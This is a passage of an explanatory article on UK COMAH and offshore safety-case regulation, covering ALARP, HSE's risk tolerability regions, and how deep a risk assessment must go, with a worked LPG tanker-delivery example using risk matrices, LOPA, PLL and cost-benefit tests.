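# Proportionate depth of risk assessment in COMAH and offshore safety cases

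## The two safety regimes and the duty behind them

In British safety law, proportionality means that the effort a company puts into analysing a danger should match the size of that danger. The principle matters most in two sets of regulations, one for sites on land that hold large quantities of dangerous substances and the other for offshore oil and gas installations. The land sites are mainly chemical works, but also include some storage depots, explosives stores and nuclear sites. Both sets of regulations require the operating company to show a regulator, in writing, that it has its plant's worst possible accidents under control. To support that document, the company may judge the risks in words, place them in broad numerical bands, or fully calculate how often accidents will happen and how many people they will kill.

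### Chemical sites

The law on land is the *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH), which came into force on 1 June 2015 and implemented most of the European Union's Seveso III Directive. The central duty, in regulation 5, requires every operator to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and to limit the harm to people and the environment if one happens. The operator must also demonstrate to the competent authority that it has done so. At most sites, the competent authority is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, acting jointly with the environment agency for England, Scotland or Wales. At nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation takes HSE's place.

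A site comes under COMAH when its stock of a listed substance reaches a set quantity, and a higher quantity moves it from the lower tier to the upper tier. For the most acutely toxic substances the two thresholds are 5 and 20 tonnes. A site that holds nothing else of concern is outside the regulations with 4 tonnes, lower-tier with 10 tonnes and upper-tier with 25 tonnes.

The general duty applies equally to both tiers, but they differ in what the operator has to write down and prepare. According to HSE's summary for operators, *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, a lower-tier company must notify the authority of its basic details and write a major accident prevention policy, usually a short document that states the company's aims and refers to the management system behind them. That system has to cover identifying and evaluating major hazards, so even a lower-tier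 operator does some risk assessment. An upper-tier operator must also produce a safety report, prepare an internal emergency plan and give the local authority the information it needs to plan for effects outside the site.

The tiers are therefore a crude first grading by danger, based on the type of substance and the tonnage. A warehouse with 19 tonnes of a highly toxic substance beside a school may threaten far more people than one with 21 tonnes on an empty estuary, yet only the estuary site needs a safety report. The upper tier also has no ceiling, so it covers a site with 2,000 tonnes as well as one with 20.

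In the safety report the operator describes the site and its surroundings, the processes and substances, the major accidents that could happen and the measures that prevent or limit them. The operator must also describe the possible accident scenarios and, in HSE's summary, "their probability or the conditions under which they might occur". This wording affects the depth of analysis because the "or" allows a report with no calculated frequencies. The operator must review the report at least every five years, and sooner if a change to the plant or new information may alter the risk. The competent authority examines each report and tells the operator its conclusions, and it must prohibit operation where the preventive or limiting measures are seriously deficient.

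COMAH has changed little since 2015. The publisher NBS's index entry *Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) lists amendments from 2015 to 2018 and none later, though a commercial index is not the official record. The government's policy paper *Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) offences*, updated in April 2026, still treats the 2015 regulations as the law in force. The main official guidance, HSE's *A guide to the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) 2015* (2015), is still in its third edition.

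### Offshore installations

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* govern safety cases offshore. They are the current form of a regime that grew out of Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, and they apply in the territorial sea around Great Britain and in designated areas of the UK continental shelf. HSE's guidance for the industry, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)(Safety Case etc) Regulations 2015* (2015), explains that older regulations from 2005 still cover estuaries and other internal waters. The "duty holder" writes the safety case. This is the operator for a production installation and the owner for any other installation, such as a mobile drilling rig.

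The offshore regime depends on the kind of accident that could happen, and has no tiers or tonnage thresholds. A "major accident" includes a fire, explosion, loss of well control or release of a dangerous substance that causes death or serious injury, or has a significant potential to. It also includes major structural damage or loss of stability with the same potential, certain diving failures, and any other work event that kills or seriously injures five or more people. A major environmental incident also counts if it results from one of these events, with some exceptions. For most of these tests, a platform that normally has nobody on board is treated as if it had a crew, so an owner cannot avoid them by leaving the platform empty.

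Under regulation 16 the duty holder must include enough detail in the safety case to demonstrate several things:

- Its management system is adequate to ensure that it complies with the law and manages its contractors satisfactorily.
- It has adequate arrangements for auditing that system.
- It has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident.
- It has evaluated the risks, assessed their likelihood and consequences, and taken (or will take) suitable measures to control them.

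The offshore regulation also requires an assessment of likelihood without specifying how far it must be quantified. Regulation 17 gives the regulator more control than COMAH does. The operator of a production installation must submit the safety case at least six months before starting up, unless the regulator allows a shorter period, and may not operate until the regulator has accepted it.

The offshore regulations changed on 6 April 2026 and now also require a safety case for offshore installations that store carbon dioxide or produce hydrogen, according to HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production*. HSE alone is the competent authority for these installations, but for oil and gas installations it shares the role with the Secretary of State. On land, a site that captures carbon dioxide comes under COMAH only if it holds other dangerous substances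 above the thresholds. The official record of the offshore regulations lists HSE's second review of how they have worked, dated July 2025.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In its principles for inspectors, HSE treats COMAH's phrase "all measures necessary" as equivalent to a duty to reduce the risk of a major accident "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). For risks to the environment, the corresponding standard is the best available technology. Although the phrase sounds absolute, HSE infers that the law accepts some remaining risk, because COMAH calls for measures to limit accidents as well as to prevent them. This is the regulator's interpretation, and the final decision rests with the courts.

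ALARP comes from case law, chiefly *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have made the roof and sides of an underground road secure. The operator weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it. The presumption is that the operator will adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, so a sacrifice somewhat greater than the benefit does not justify refusing.

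HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* illustrates the test with two extremes. It calls spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees obviously grossly disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously proportionate. The second judgement depends on how likely the explosion is, which HSE leaves out. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year and the plant will run for another 20 years, the expected number of deaths is 150 × 1/10,000 × 20, or 0.3. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular for inspectors, puts the value of preventing one death at about £1.65 million at 2008 prices. Counting deaths alone, preventing the explosion is therefore worth about £495,000, and the £1 million measure costs about twice its benefit. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, the benefit falls to about £50,000 and the measure costs about twenty times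 as much.

HSE has no formula for how large a multiple counts as "gross", only the principle that the multiple should rise with the risk. In a companion circular from its former Hazardous Installations Directorate, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, it gave rough figures of at least 1, and possibly 2, where the risk is already close to negligible, and at least 10 where it is close to intolerable. HSE now marks both circulars as withdrawn, so the figures are a guide to its past thinking and not a current rule. On those figures, the operator would probably have to pay for the measure at 1 in 10,000 and would have a good case for refusing at 1 in 100,000. These two frequencies differ by a factor of ten, and HSE also warned in the companion circular that an estimate of accident frequency can be out by that much or more. An operator that relies on such a calculation to turn down a safety measure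 therefore needs reliable frequency estimates.

HSE does not consider whether a particular company can afford a measure, since that would allow financially weaker firms to be more dangerous. Nor will it accept a significantly cheaper option that protects people less if the better one passes the test. However, an old plant may lawfully carry a higher remaining risk than a new one, because adding a safeguard to an existing plant can cost much more than including it in a new design.

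Most decisions don't need this calculation, because the operator can compare its controls with good practice, meaning the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law for that hazard. They appear in approved codes of practice, HSE guidance and recognised industry standards. The people who agreed the standard have already weighed risk against cost, so an operator that follows it seldom has to do so again. An operator that prefers another method must show that the method works at least as well.

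HSE also expects good practice as a minimum, "irrespective of situation based risk estimates", so an operator cannot use a low calculated risk to justify controls below the recognised standard. A measure does not count as good practice just because it is common, since a whole industry's practice can fall short of ALARP.

Good practice tends to be incomplete where the potential harm is greatest. HSE acknowledges that there may be no standard that covers all the risks of an installation that needs a safety case, and it said in the companion circular that most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public. Offshore hydrogen production probably has the same gap because it has so little operating history. In such cases the operator follows whatever good practice exists and then considers what more it could do. Professional judgement is often enough to decide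 this, but where it is not, the operator may need to compare costs and benefits formally.

### Three regions of risk

The ALARP test works inside a wider framework, which began with nuclear power. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear stations. HSE later extended the approach to all workplace hazards in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which it still publishes. The framework divides risk into three regions. For the individual risk of death, meaning the yearly chance that the activity kills a particular person, HSE suggests these boundaries:

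| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | HSE rules the activity out, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between the upper limit and 1 in a million | The operator must assess the risk properly, keep it ALARP and review it periodically |
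| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE does not usually ask for more, though the operator must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

HSE calls these figures guidelines for use with common sense, and says the upper limits "rarely bite". One reason is that most industries do much better. In 1999/2000 the death rate for workers in mining and quarrying, a group that included offshore oil and gas, was 1 in 14,564, well inside the tolerable region. Another reason is that public concern often determines whether a hazard is acceptable, even when the risk to any one person is below the limit. A chemical works can pose a small risk to each of its neighbours and still be capable of killing hundreds of them in one accident. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for any single major industrial site, and regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable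 if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

The highest risk in the middle region is a thousand times the lowest for workers, and a hundred times the lowest for the public. A plant near the top and a plant near the bottom both have to show that their risks are ALARP, but it would be odd to expect the same amount of work from each.

### Danger, spending and depth of analysis

People often confuse how dangerous a site is, how much its operator must spend on controls, and how deeply the operator must analyse the risk. They do so because the three tend to increase together, but one can increase without the others.

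A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its severity. A tank of chlorine is equally hazardous whether its valves are good or bad, but good valves lower the risk.

How much an operator must spend on safety measures depends on good practice and on whether the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If the recognised standard for a storage tank requires an expensive second containment wall, the operator must build it, without needing a risk calculation to show this. Another operator may pay for months of numerical modelling, correctly conclude that no further measure is reasonably practicable, and spend nothing more on the plant.

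The depth of analysis depends on how much the operator needs to know and prove before anyone can trust the conclusion. HSE's principle is that the greater the initial risk, the more rigorously the operator must show that it has reduced the risk far enough. In the COMAH circular, HSE told inspectors to consider proportionality separately for the rigour of the risk assessment and for the depth of the argument that risks are ALARP. It added that proportionality might also affect how many times cost must exceed benefit to count as grossly disproportionate. Separating these questions guards against misuse of the word "proportionate". A company with a simple, well-understood hazard may write a shorter analysis than a refinery, but the simplicity of the hazard doesn't justify weaker controls than good practice requires.

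The regulations require a demonstration but specify little about the depth of analysis, which is mostly determined by HSE's guidance and the judgement of its inspectors.

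## Qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantified assessment compared

HSE distinguishes three types of risk assessment by how far the operator puts numbers on the risk. The definitions come from HSE's *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for sites that store liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), which HSE wrote for its inspectors under the 1999 version of COMAH:

- Qualitative risk assessment is the "comprehensive identification and description of hazards" that an activity poses to people or the environment. The operator takes a representative selection of examples and compares them with standards and good practice.
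- Semi-quantitative risk assessment describes how often accidents might happen and how far their effects might reach, partly in words and partly in numbers. The operator may sort events into "broad categories" of likelihood and consequence, to compare them and set priorities.
- Quantitative (or quantified) risk assessment, usually shortened to QRA, produces "a numerical representation of the frequency and extent" of a specified level of harm to specified people or the environment. The operator then compares the results with specified risk criteria.

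The three types of assessment overlap. Even a "qualitative" safety report contains some numbers, because COMAH requires the operator to work out the extent and severity of representative major accidents. For the worst one, HSE expects an estimate of the deaths and serious injuries. A qualitative report usually does not calculate how often these accidents are likely to happen.

At the quantified end, HSE warns its inspectors that QRA need not mean a full numerical analysis with risk contours (lines on a map joining places of equal risk) and FN curves. How much the operator quantifies, and in what form, depends on the site. An operator might calculate the frequency of one dangerous operation, put a dozen others in bands and describe the rest in words. The three types are therefore best understood as parts of a continuum.

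### What changes at each stage

An assessment of any depth has five stages. The operator identifies the hazards, works out the consequences of each accident, judges how often it will happen, estimates the harm to people and presents the result. Depth affects every stage except hazard identification, which must be complete even in the simplest assessment.

HSE calls missed hazards the largest source of error in risk assessment. An operator that gets an accident's frequency wrong by a factor of ten still has the accident on its list and may have good controls for it. An accident that nobody thought of is left out of every later calculation, and the final result does not show that it is missing. In HSE's specimen criticism for inspectors, a report that omits the sudden failure of a whole storage vessel does not meet the criterion, and the operator has to supply more information. The operator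 of a simple site has to search for hazards as carefully as the operator of a refinery, although its list will be shorter because the site has fewer ways to go wrong.

On a complex plant the usual method is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the design section by section and asks what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or reversed. On a simpler site the team may rely on checklists, past accidents and a step-by-step review of each job. Either method has to cover human failures. HSE says these contribute to up to 80% of industrial accidents, and to 50% even in highly automated oil refineries. It finds that safety reports often consider only a worker who forgets to act. These reports leave out workers who do the wrong thing or deliberately break a rule, mistakes by maintenance staff, and equipment that fails at the same moment as a person.

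Once the list is complete, the operator can decide which accidents to study closely. If six failures would release LPG at a similar rate, HSE accepts a detailed description of the consequences of one, provided the operator also evaluates the relative likelihood of the others. The operator may also set aside leaks too small to hurt anyone, though a small leak into a confined space can explode and cause a more serious accident. Meteor strikes can usually be excluded, but not a pipe breaking right across.

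A shallow assessment of consequences may take the reach of a fire or gas cloud from published guidance or a simple calculation. A deep one uses computer models and repeats the calculation for different hole sizes, wind directions and weather conditions. Three hole sizes, twelve wind directions, two types of weather and either immediate or delayed ignition give 144 cases for a single pipe.

The types of assessment differ most in how they treat frequency. In its *Safety Report Assessment Guide* for chemical warehouses, HSE expects few operators to calculate the probability of a fire in detail, and accepts historical data and surveys of past warehouse fires. A semi-quantitative assessment puts each accident in a frequency band, often a factor of ten wide. In a QRA, the analyst may draw a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident through the combinations of failures that could cause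 it, and an event tree, which works forwards from a failure through its possible outcomes.

Estimating harm can be as simple as assuming that everyone within reach of a fire dies. With more effort, the analyst can estimate the chance of death at each distance, allowing for how long people spend there and whether they are indoors.

| Stage | Qualitative | Semi-quantitative | Quantified |
|---|---|---|---|
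| Identifying hazards | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Consequences | Extent and severity of a few representative accidents | Simple calculations, sorted into severity bands | Models covering many release sizes and weather conditions |
| Frequency | Words, supported by past experience | Bands | Calculation from failure rates |
| Harm to people | Everyone within reach assumed to die | Rough range of deaths | Chance of death by location and time spent there |
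| Presentation | Comparison with good practice | Risk matrix or table of safeguards | Individual risk and potential loss of life, sometimes with FN curves and contours |

### A tanker delivery assessed in words

Suppose a site receives 200 road tankers of LPG (propane or butane kept liquid by pressure) a year. At each delivery, the driver connects a flexible hose between the tanker and the site's storage vessel. If the hose breaks, the liquid escapes and quickly boils into a flammable gas. The gas is heavier than air, so it spreads along the ground until it disperses or reaches an ignition source.

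A qualitative assessment of an LPG delivery starts with the ways the LPG could escape. The driver might pull away with the hose still attached, a worn hose might burst, or a badly made coupling might come apart. The operator then lists its precautions against each and compares them with good practice for these deliveries.

A bow-tie diagram is a common way to set this out. The accident, here the escape of LPG from the hose, is the knot in the middle. Lines connect it to its causes on the left and its possible outcomes on the right, such as a jet of burning gas or a fire that flashes back through the cloud. The analyst marks the safeguards as barriers on these lines. Wheel chocks and an interlock that holds the brakes on while the hose is connected go on the left, between the driver's mistake and the broken hose. Hose inspections and pressure tests also go on the left, on the line from wear.

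An emergency shut-off valve normally goes on the right of a bow-tie diagram. In its guidance on hose failures in *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017), HSE points out that an emergency shutdown system shortens a release but does not by itself make one less likely. The exception, which belongs on the left, is a system that detects the tanker moving and shuts the valve before the hose parts.

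The operator can see from the bow-tie which causes have no barrier and which barriers good practice requires but the site lacks. That may be enough to decide whether to fit a remotely operated shut-off valve, which staff can close from a safe distance. According to HSE's *Emergency Isolation*, the purpose of HSE's guidance on this question was to give criteria for deciding when such a valve counts as good practice. An operator that meets the criteria fits the valve or something equally effective, and does not need to know how often hoses break.

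If the criteria don't settle the matter, a qualitative assessment adds little. It is also a poor way to rank different kinds of accident. HSE notes that without numbers it is difficult to tell whether a "medium likelihood" accident that kills a few people is worse than a "very low likelihood" one that kills many. In that case, HSE expects the operator to show that both risks are tolerable.

### The delivery in bands

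A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Companies draw up their own, and the one below is only an illustration.

| Yearly frequency | Injuries only | 1 to 10 deaths | More than 10 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Medium | High | Very high |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | Low | Low | Medium |

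The grid roughly multiplies frequency by consequence to give risk, in the sense of expected harm. Taking logs turns this into addition: log(risk) = log(frequency) + log(consequence). When each band is ten times as large as the one before, a step along either side of the grid changes the risk by about a factor of ten, and cells on the same diagonal have roughly equal risk.

If the assessment team judges that a burning release from the hose would kill one or two people and happen less than once in 10,000 years, the accident goes in the middle cell. The operator can then compare it with the other possible accidents on the site and deal with the "high" ones first. The operator can also see the effect of a large improvement. For example, a valve that makes fatal fires ten times rarer would move the accident down a row, from medium to low. A measure that only halves the frequency might leave the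 accident in the same cell, so the operator can't use the matrix to decide whether to buy it.

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is more exact, because it estimates the frequency of one accident from the safeguards that stand in its way. The formula is

f = f₀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where f₀ is the yearly frequency of the event that starts the sequence and each p is the chance that one layer of protection fails when needed. Suppose that drivers try to leave before disconnecting the hose once in 250 deliveries, which is 0.8 times a year at this site. The wheel chocks fail to hold the tanker 1 time in 10, and the brake interlock fails 1 time in 100. The hose then breaks 0.8 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.0008 times a year. If 1 release in 10 ignites, there is a fire 0.00008 times a year, or 8 times in 100,000 years.

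The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning that whatever starts the sequence or defeats one layer does not also defeat the next. The chocks may not be independent, because the driver probably handles both them and the hose, and a driver who wrongly believes that the delivery is finished may already have removed them. If so, they should be given no credit, and the estimated frequency of the hose breaking is ten times higher.

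LOPA lets the operator decide whether it has enough safeguards. If the company's own target for an accident of this severity is 1 in 100,000 a year, a frequency of 8 in 100,000 is eight times too high. The operator needs one more independent layer that fails no more than 1 time in 8. A shut-off valve that fails 1 time in 10 would be enough.

### The delivery calculated

In a quantified assessment the frequency of hose failure comes from recorded experience or a fault tree. For an average site HSE gives 4 complete hose failures per million deliveries. The calculation then runs as follows:

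- Hose failures: 200 × 4/1,000,000 = 0.0008 a year, or one in 1,250 years.
- Ignited releases: 0.0008 × 1/10 = 0.00008 a year, or 8 in 100,000 years.
- Deaths: 0.00008 × 2 = 0.00016 a year.

The 1 in 10 chance of ignition and the 2 deaths, of the driver and a site worker, are assumptions for the sake of the example. The last line is the potential loss of life (PLL), the expected number of deaths a year. For a whole site, the analyst adds up all the accidents:

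PLL = Σ fᵢ × Nᵢ

where fᵢ is the yearly frequency of accident i and Nᵢ is the number of people it kills. Offshore, PLL also has a use outside the safety case, since it is one of the measures by which HSE decides which installations to inspect first, according to HSE's *Offshore accident and failure frequency data sources*.

HSE publishes different hose failure rates for different standards of protection. A "basic" site has one precaution against drivers pulling away, such as wheel chocks, and carries out pressure or leak tests. An "average" site has two such precautions and also inspects its hoses. A site with "multi safety systems" adds a device that shuts off the flow if the tanker does start to move. With the other assumptions unchanged, the results are:

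| Type of site | Hose failures per million deliveries | Average time between fires | PLL per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 40 | 1,250 years | 0.0016 |
| Average | 4 | 12,500 years | 0.00016 |
| Multi safety systems | 0.2 | 250,000 years | 0.000008 |

The risk at the basic site is 200 times that at the best one, although both receive the same deliveries of the same substance. Choosing the wrong category would therefore matter far more than most later refinements to the calculation.

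The rates have limits. HSE derived them for chlorine deliveries, though it considers them applicable to similar operations. It intended the whole data set for advice on building near hazardous sites, but it allows operators to use the figures as a starting point in safety reports where they have no data of their own. The calculation above also leaves out small leaks. HSE expects 6.4 of these per million deliveries at both the average site and the best-protected site. That is more than the number of complete failures at the average site and 32 times the number at the best-protected site, so an analyst there could not reasonably ignore them.

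PLL measures the total harm but not how it falls on particular people. For that the analyst calculates individual risk:

IR = Σ fᵢ × aᵢ × vᵢ

where aᵢ is the chance that the person is present when accident i happens and vᵢ is the chance that it then kills them. If the same site worker attends every delivery, and would certainly die in a fire, that worker's risk at the average site is 0.00008 a year, or 1 in 12,500. This is in the tolerable region. If four workers share the job equally, the risk to each falls to 1 in 50,000 while the PLL stays exactly the same. At the basic site a single worker would face a risk of 1 in 1,250, just inside HSE's upper limit of 1 in 1,000, from this one task alone.

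Neither figure reveals whether the deaths would come one at a time or all at once, which is the purpose of an FN curve. For each number of deaths N, the analyst adds up the frequencies of all accidents that kill at least that many people:

F(N) = Σ fᵢ, over every accident with Nᵢ ≥ N

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the fires heats the tanker until it bursts, and that the resulting fireball kills 20 people instead of 2. The curve then starts at 8 in 100,000 a year for one or two deaths, drops to 8 in 10 million for 3 to 20, and ends there. The PLL rises by only 9%, from 0.00016 to about 0.000174. An operator looking only at the PLL would hardly notice that the delivery could now kill the neighbours.

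For a single hose, this curve has only one step and adds little to a one-sentence description. It becomes useful on a site with dozens of possible accidents and a town nearby, where the analyst can compare the combined curve with a criterion such as HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more.

### Whether the shut-off valve is worth its cost

With a PLL the operator can ask whether a safety measure that good practice does not already require is reasonably practicable. The test compares the cost of the measure, C, with the value of the deaths it prevents:

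C ÷ (ΔPLL × V × T)

Here ΔPLL is the reduction in yearly PLL, V is the value of preventing one death and T is the number of years the measure will work. If the answer exceeds the multiple that counts as gross disproportion, the operator may refuse the measure. The current value of V, from HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, is £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of this is for the loss of life itself and the rest is for financial costs such as lost output.

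At the average site, a valve that removes 90% of the risk reduces the PLL by 0.000144 a year. This is worth 0.000144 × £2,264,000, or about £326 a year and £6,520 over 20 years. If the valve costs £30,000 to install and £1,000 a year to test and maintain, its total cost over the same period is £50,000, or 7.7 times its benefit. Discounting, which gives less weight to later years, raises this ratio only slightly, to 7.9, at the rates HSE recommends (3.5% for costs and 1.5% for safety benefits).

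Whether a ratio of 7.7 is grossly disproportionate depends on who is at risk. According to HSE, its nuclear inspectors started from a multiple of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. Its major hazards inspectors used similar rules of thumb. Both victims in the example are workers, so the operator might argue that 7.7 is well over the limit and refuse to fit the valve.

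Two problems weaken that argument. HSE warns in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* that the inputs can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more. Unless the operator has used the extreme values, exceeding the multiple by less than that factor is not a compelling reason to refuse. Here the ratio of 7.7 exceeds the multiple of 3 by a factor of only 2.6. The calculation also counts only deaths, although HSE expects injuries to be included. In HSE's worked example of a chemical plant explosion, deaths account for 72% of the benefit. If the same proportion held for the hose, the ratio would fall to about 5.5. On these figures the operator should fit the valve.

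The other two types of site are easier to judge. At the basic site the benefit over 20 years is about £65,000, so the valve is worth more than it costs even before HSE's bias towards safety is applied. The best-protected site already needs a shut-off valve as part of its protection against drivers pulling away. A further valve that removed 90% of the remaining risk would bring a benefit of about £330, so the operator could with some confidence refuse to spend £50,000 on it.

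The weakest number in the calculation is the 90%. HSE estimates that a remotely operated valve fails to close 3 times in 100, including human error. This error need not be carelessness, since HSE observes that a worker may hesitate to press an emergency button if a shutdown would be very expensive. Even when the valve works, some gas escapes first. An event tree for the average site, starting from 0.0008 hose failures a year, has these branches:

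- The valve fails to close (3%) and the gas ignites (10%): 0.0000024 fires a year.
- The valve closes (97%) but the gas already released ignites (0.72%): 0.0000056 fires a year.

Together these make 0.000008 fires a year, which meets the required 90% reduction. However, this requires the chance of ignition to fall from 10% to less than 1% whenever the valve closes. That is plausible if the gas usually has to drift some distance before it reaches a flame or a spark. If half the ignitions would happen before anyone could close the valve, the valve would remove only 48.5% of the risk. The ratio of cost to benefit would rise to about 14, and the operator would have a good case for refusing on the multiple for workers, though still not on a multiple of 10.

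The operator therefore needs to know how fast the valve will close, and whether a larger fire could reach the public. A valve that closes automatically when it detects a leak fails 1 time in 100, according to HSE's figures. Its better reliability is worth just £7 a year here, so the main reason to pay for an automatic valve would be its speed.

The published rates also suggest an alternative, a device that cuts off the flow when the tanker moves. Complete hose failures are 95% lower at the best site than at the average one, and this device is the difference in equipment between them. It prevents the large release instead of shortening it, so its benefit does not depend on how soon the gas ignites. An operator already pricing a shut-off valve should also find out the cost of adding a movement detector to trigger it.

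### Why a shallow assessment has to be more cautious

The middle cell of the matrix covers frequencies from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year and between 1 and 10 deaths, so the PLL of an accident in that cell could be anything from 0.00001 to 0.001, a hundredfold range. Two operators could both place the accident in the correct cell and still reach opposite decisions about the £50,000 valve. If one assumed the lowest PLL, it would conclude that the valve cost more than 120 times its benefit and leave it out. The other, assuming the highest, would put the ratio at 1.2 and install it.

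An operator that has done only the shallow assessment cannot know where in the range the accident lies, so it has to assume the bad end. Overestimating the risk is also the less serious mistake, because the operator only buys a valve it could lawfully have refused, whereas people may die for lack of one if it underestimates the risk. Without this rule, operators would have an incentive to do less analysis, because a vaguer estimate would leave more room for a convenient answer.

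HSE applies the same reasoning to weak evidence. It does not accept an unsupported statement that an accident has a probability below one in a million, and it tells inspectors to fail a frequency analysis that is sparse, poorly documented and somewhat optimistic. An operator that finds the cautious assumptions too expensive can replace them with better evidence. In the example, the shallow assessment would lead the operator to buy the £50,000 valve. Fault trees and ignition studies might show that the valve was unnecessary, but the operator would have to pay for them, and they might cost more than they could save.

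Cautious estimates can distort an operator's ranking of its hazards. If the operator overstates the risk from a hose tenfold but estimates the risk from a storage vessel realistically, it may spend its money on the hose when the vessel is more dangerous. It therefore has to be about equally cautious with every hazard, or rank them using realistic estimates and add caution when it decides what to build.

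## How the depth is set for a chemical site

HSE does not expect every site to calculate every risk in full, although doing so could replace most of these cautious assumptions. It tells its inspectors to form a view on proportionality before they test a safety report against the detailed criteria. Without that view, an inspector could not tell whether a report with no calculated frequencies was sensibly short or had a serious gap.

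### What goes into the decision

In its guide for petroleum gas sites, HSE says that two things essentially determine the depth: how bad the worst possible accident would be, and how much risk remains after the operator's existing precautions. To judge them, an inspector looks at:

- the quantity of each dangerous substance, the size of the vessels, and how toxic or flammable the contents are
- the location of the site in relation to the people around it
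- how densely people live nearby, and whether there are schools or hospitals
- the number of people on the site
- how individual risk changes with distance from the plant.

The casualty figure for the worst accident comes from the assessment of "extent and severity" that every safety report must contain. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, a circular for inspectors, covers this duty. Extent roughly means how far the effects reach, and severity means what they do to the people there, so the same accident at two identical tanks in different surroundings has the same extent but different severity. Many operators were reluctant to give casualty figures that would go on a public register, but HSE's solicitors confirmed that HSE could insist on them.

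A circle on a map, with a commentary on who is inside it, may be enough for an explosion that spreads equally in all directions. For a toxic cloud or a jet of burning gas, HSE also expects the operator to discuss the wind, the weather, the typical width of the cloud and where people are.

Giving credit for existing precautions creates a loophole. An operator that believes its precautions are excellent will estimate a low remaining risk, and may then do only a shallow assessment without testing that belief. Using the worst-case death toll to help set the depth limits this problem, because most precautions make an accident less likely without reducing the number of people it could kill. For example, if a release from a chlorine tank could kill 300 people, fitting a better valve doesn't lower that number.

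The neighbours may also include other hazardous sites. HSE studied this problem at Canvey Island in Essex, where several companies' plants exposed the same residents to risk. In its first study, published in 1978, HSE found the risks unacceptable. Its estimates in the second, published in 1981, were about 20 times lower, after the companies had agreed to improvements and analysts had better methods. The highest individual risk was still about 1 in 29,000 a year, but HSE decided that no further reduction was necessary. When critics called this too lenient, HSE replied that it was not tied to a particular number and had to judge each case on its facts. But it concluded that where several sites endanger one person, their combined risk must be ALARP and below 1 in 10,000 a year. A modest depot beside a refinery may therefore need a deeper assessment than the same depot alone.

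### How depth rises with risk

HSE gave its fullest account of the rule in the withdrawn circular *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (SPC/Permissioning/37). The operator starts from the existing risk, before adding any new safety measures. The nearer that risk is to the intolerable limit, the deeper the analysis has to be. The risk assessment moves gradually from qualitative at low risk to fully quantified at high risk. HSE applied the same rule to the ALARP argument and to the amount an operator should be willing to spend.

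In the ALARP argument, the operator explains what more it could do about each major accident and why it has not done it. If the risk is broadly acceptable, the operator may do this by showing that it follows current standards relevant to its plant. If the risk is in the tolerable region, the operator must look for further measures at its own site, and search more thoroughly as the risk rises. It can give its reasons for rejecting a measure in words when the risk is low, but may need figures for cost and benefit when the risk is high. Even so, in its older guide for petroleum gas, HSE told inspectors not to expect detailed cost-benefit calculations in the safety report. It wanted a list of practical improvements, with a justification for each one the operator had not made.

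The spending test depends on the disproportion factor, the multiple of the benefit above which a cost is grossly disproportionate. In the circular, HSE assumed a minimum factor of 1 in the tolerable region and mentioned a suggested upper value of 10. In the companion circular, however, HSE treated 10 as the minimum at the boundary with the intolerable region. Inspectors could also raise the factor if a hospital, or many children or elderly people, would be hard to evacuate.

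HSE admitted that it was unclear how the factor should rise between the two ends, and the choice can determine whether an operator has to buy a measure. For a neighbour whose risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the lower limit for the public and a tenth of the upper one, the factor is 5.5 if it rises from 1 to 10 by equal steps for each tenfold increase in risk, but only about 1.8 if it rises linearly with the risk itself. The operator would have to pay for a measure costing three times its benefit in the first case but not in the second.

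### Choosing the depth before knowing the risk

The rule is circular because an operator has to know the risk to choose how deeply to assess it. An operator that badly underestimates its worst accident may conclude that it needs only a brief assessment, which is unlikely to correct the mistake.

HSE decided to start with a rough estimate. It accepted that a full QRA was the best way to study societal risk, but also that operators with limited time and money were reluctant to do one. Its specialists therefore developed ARICOMAH, the COMAH Approximate Risk Integral, as a quick check for inspectors. *QuickFN* (Fowler, Reston and colleagues, 2004) explains that an inspector using ARICOMAH needs only the frequency of the worst accident and the largest number of people it could harm. Every safety report should already contain the second figure.

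To fill in all the smaller accidents, the inspector assumes a shape for the FN curve, the graph of how often accidents kill N or more people. On logarithmic scales the curve becomes a straight line with a slope of −1, so accidents that kill at least ten times as many people happen a tenth as often. HSE says that past accidents support this slope, and refers readers to Hirst and Carter (2002), the paper in which HSE staff published the method. If the worst accident kills M people and happens f times a year, the line is:

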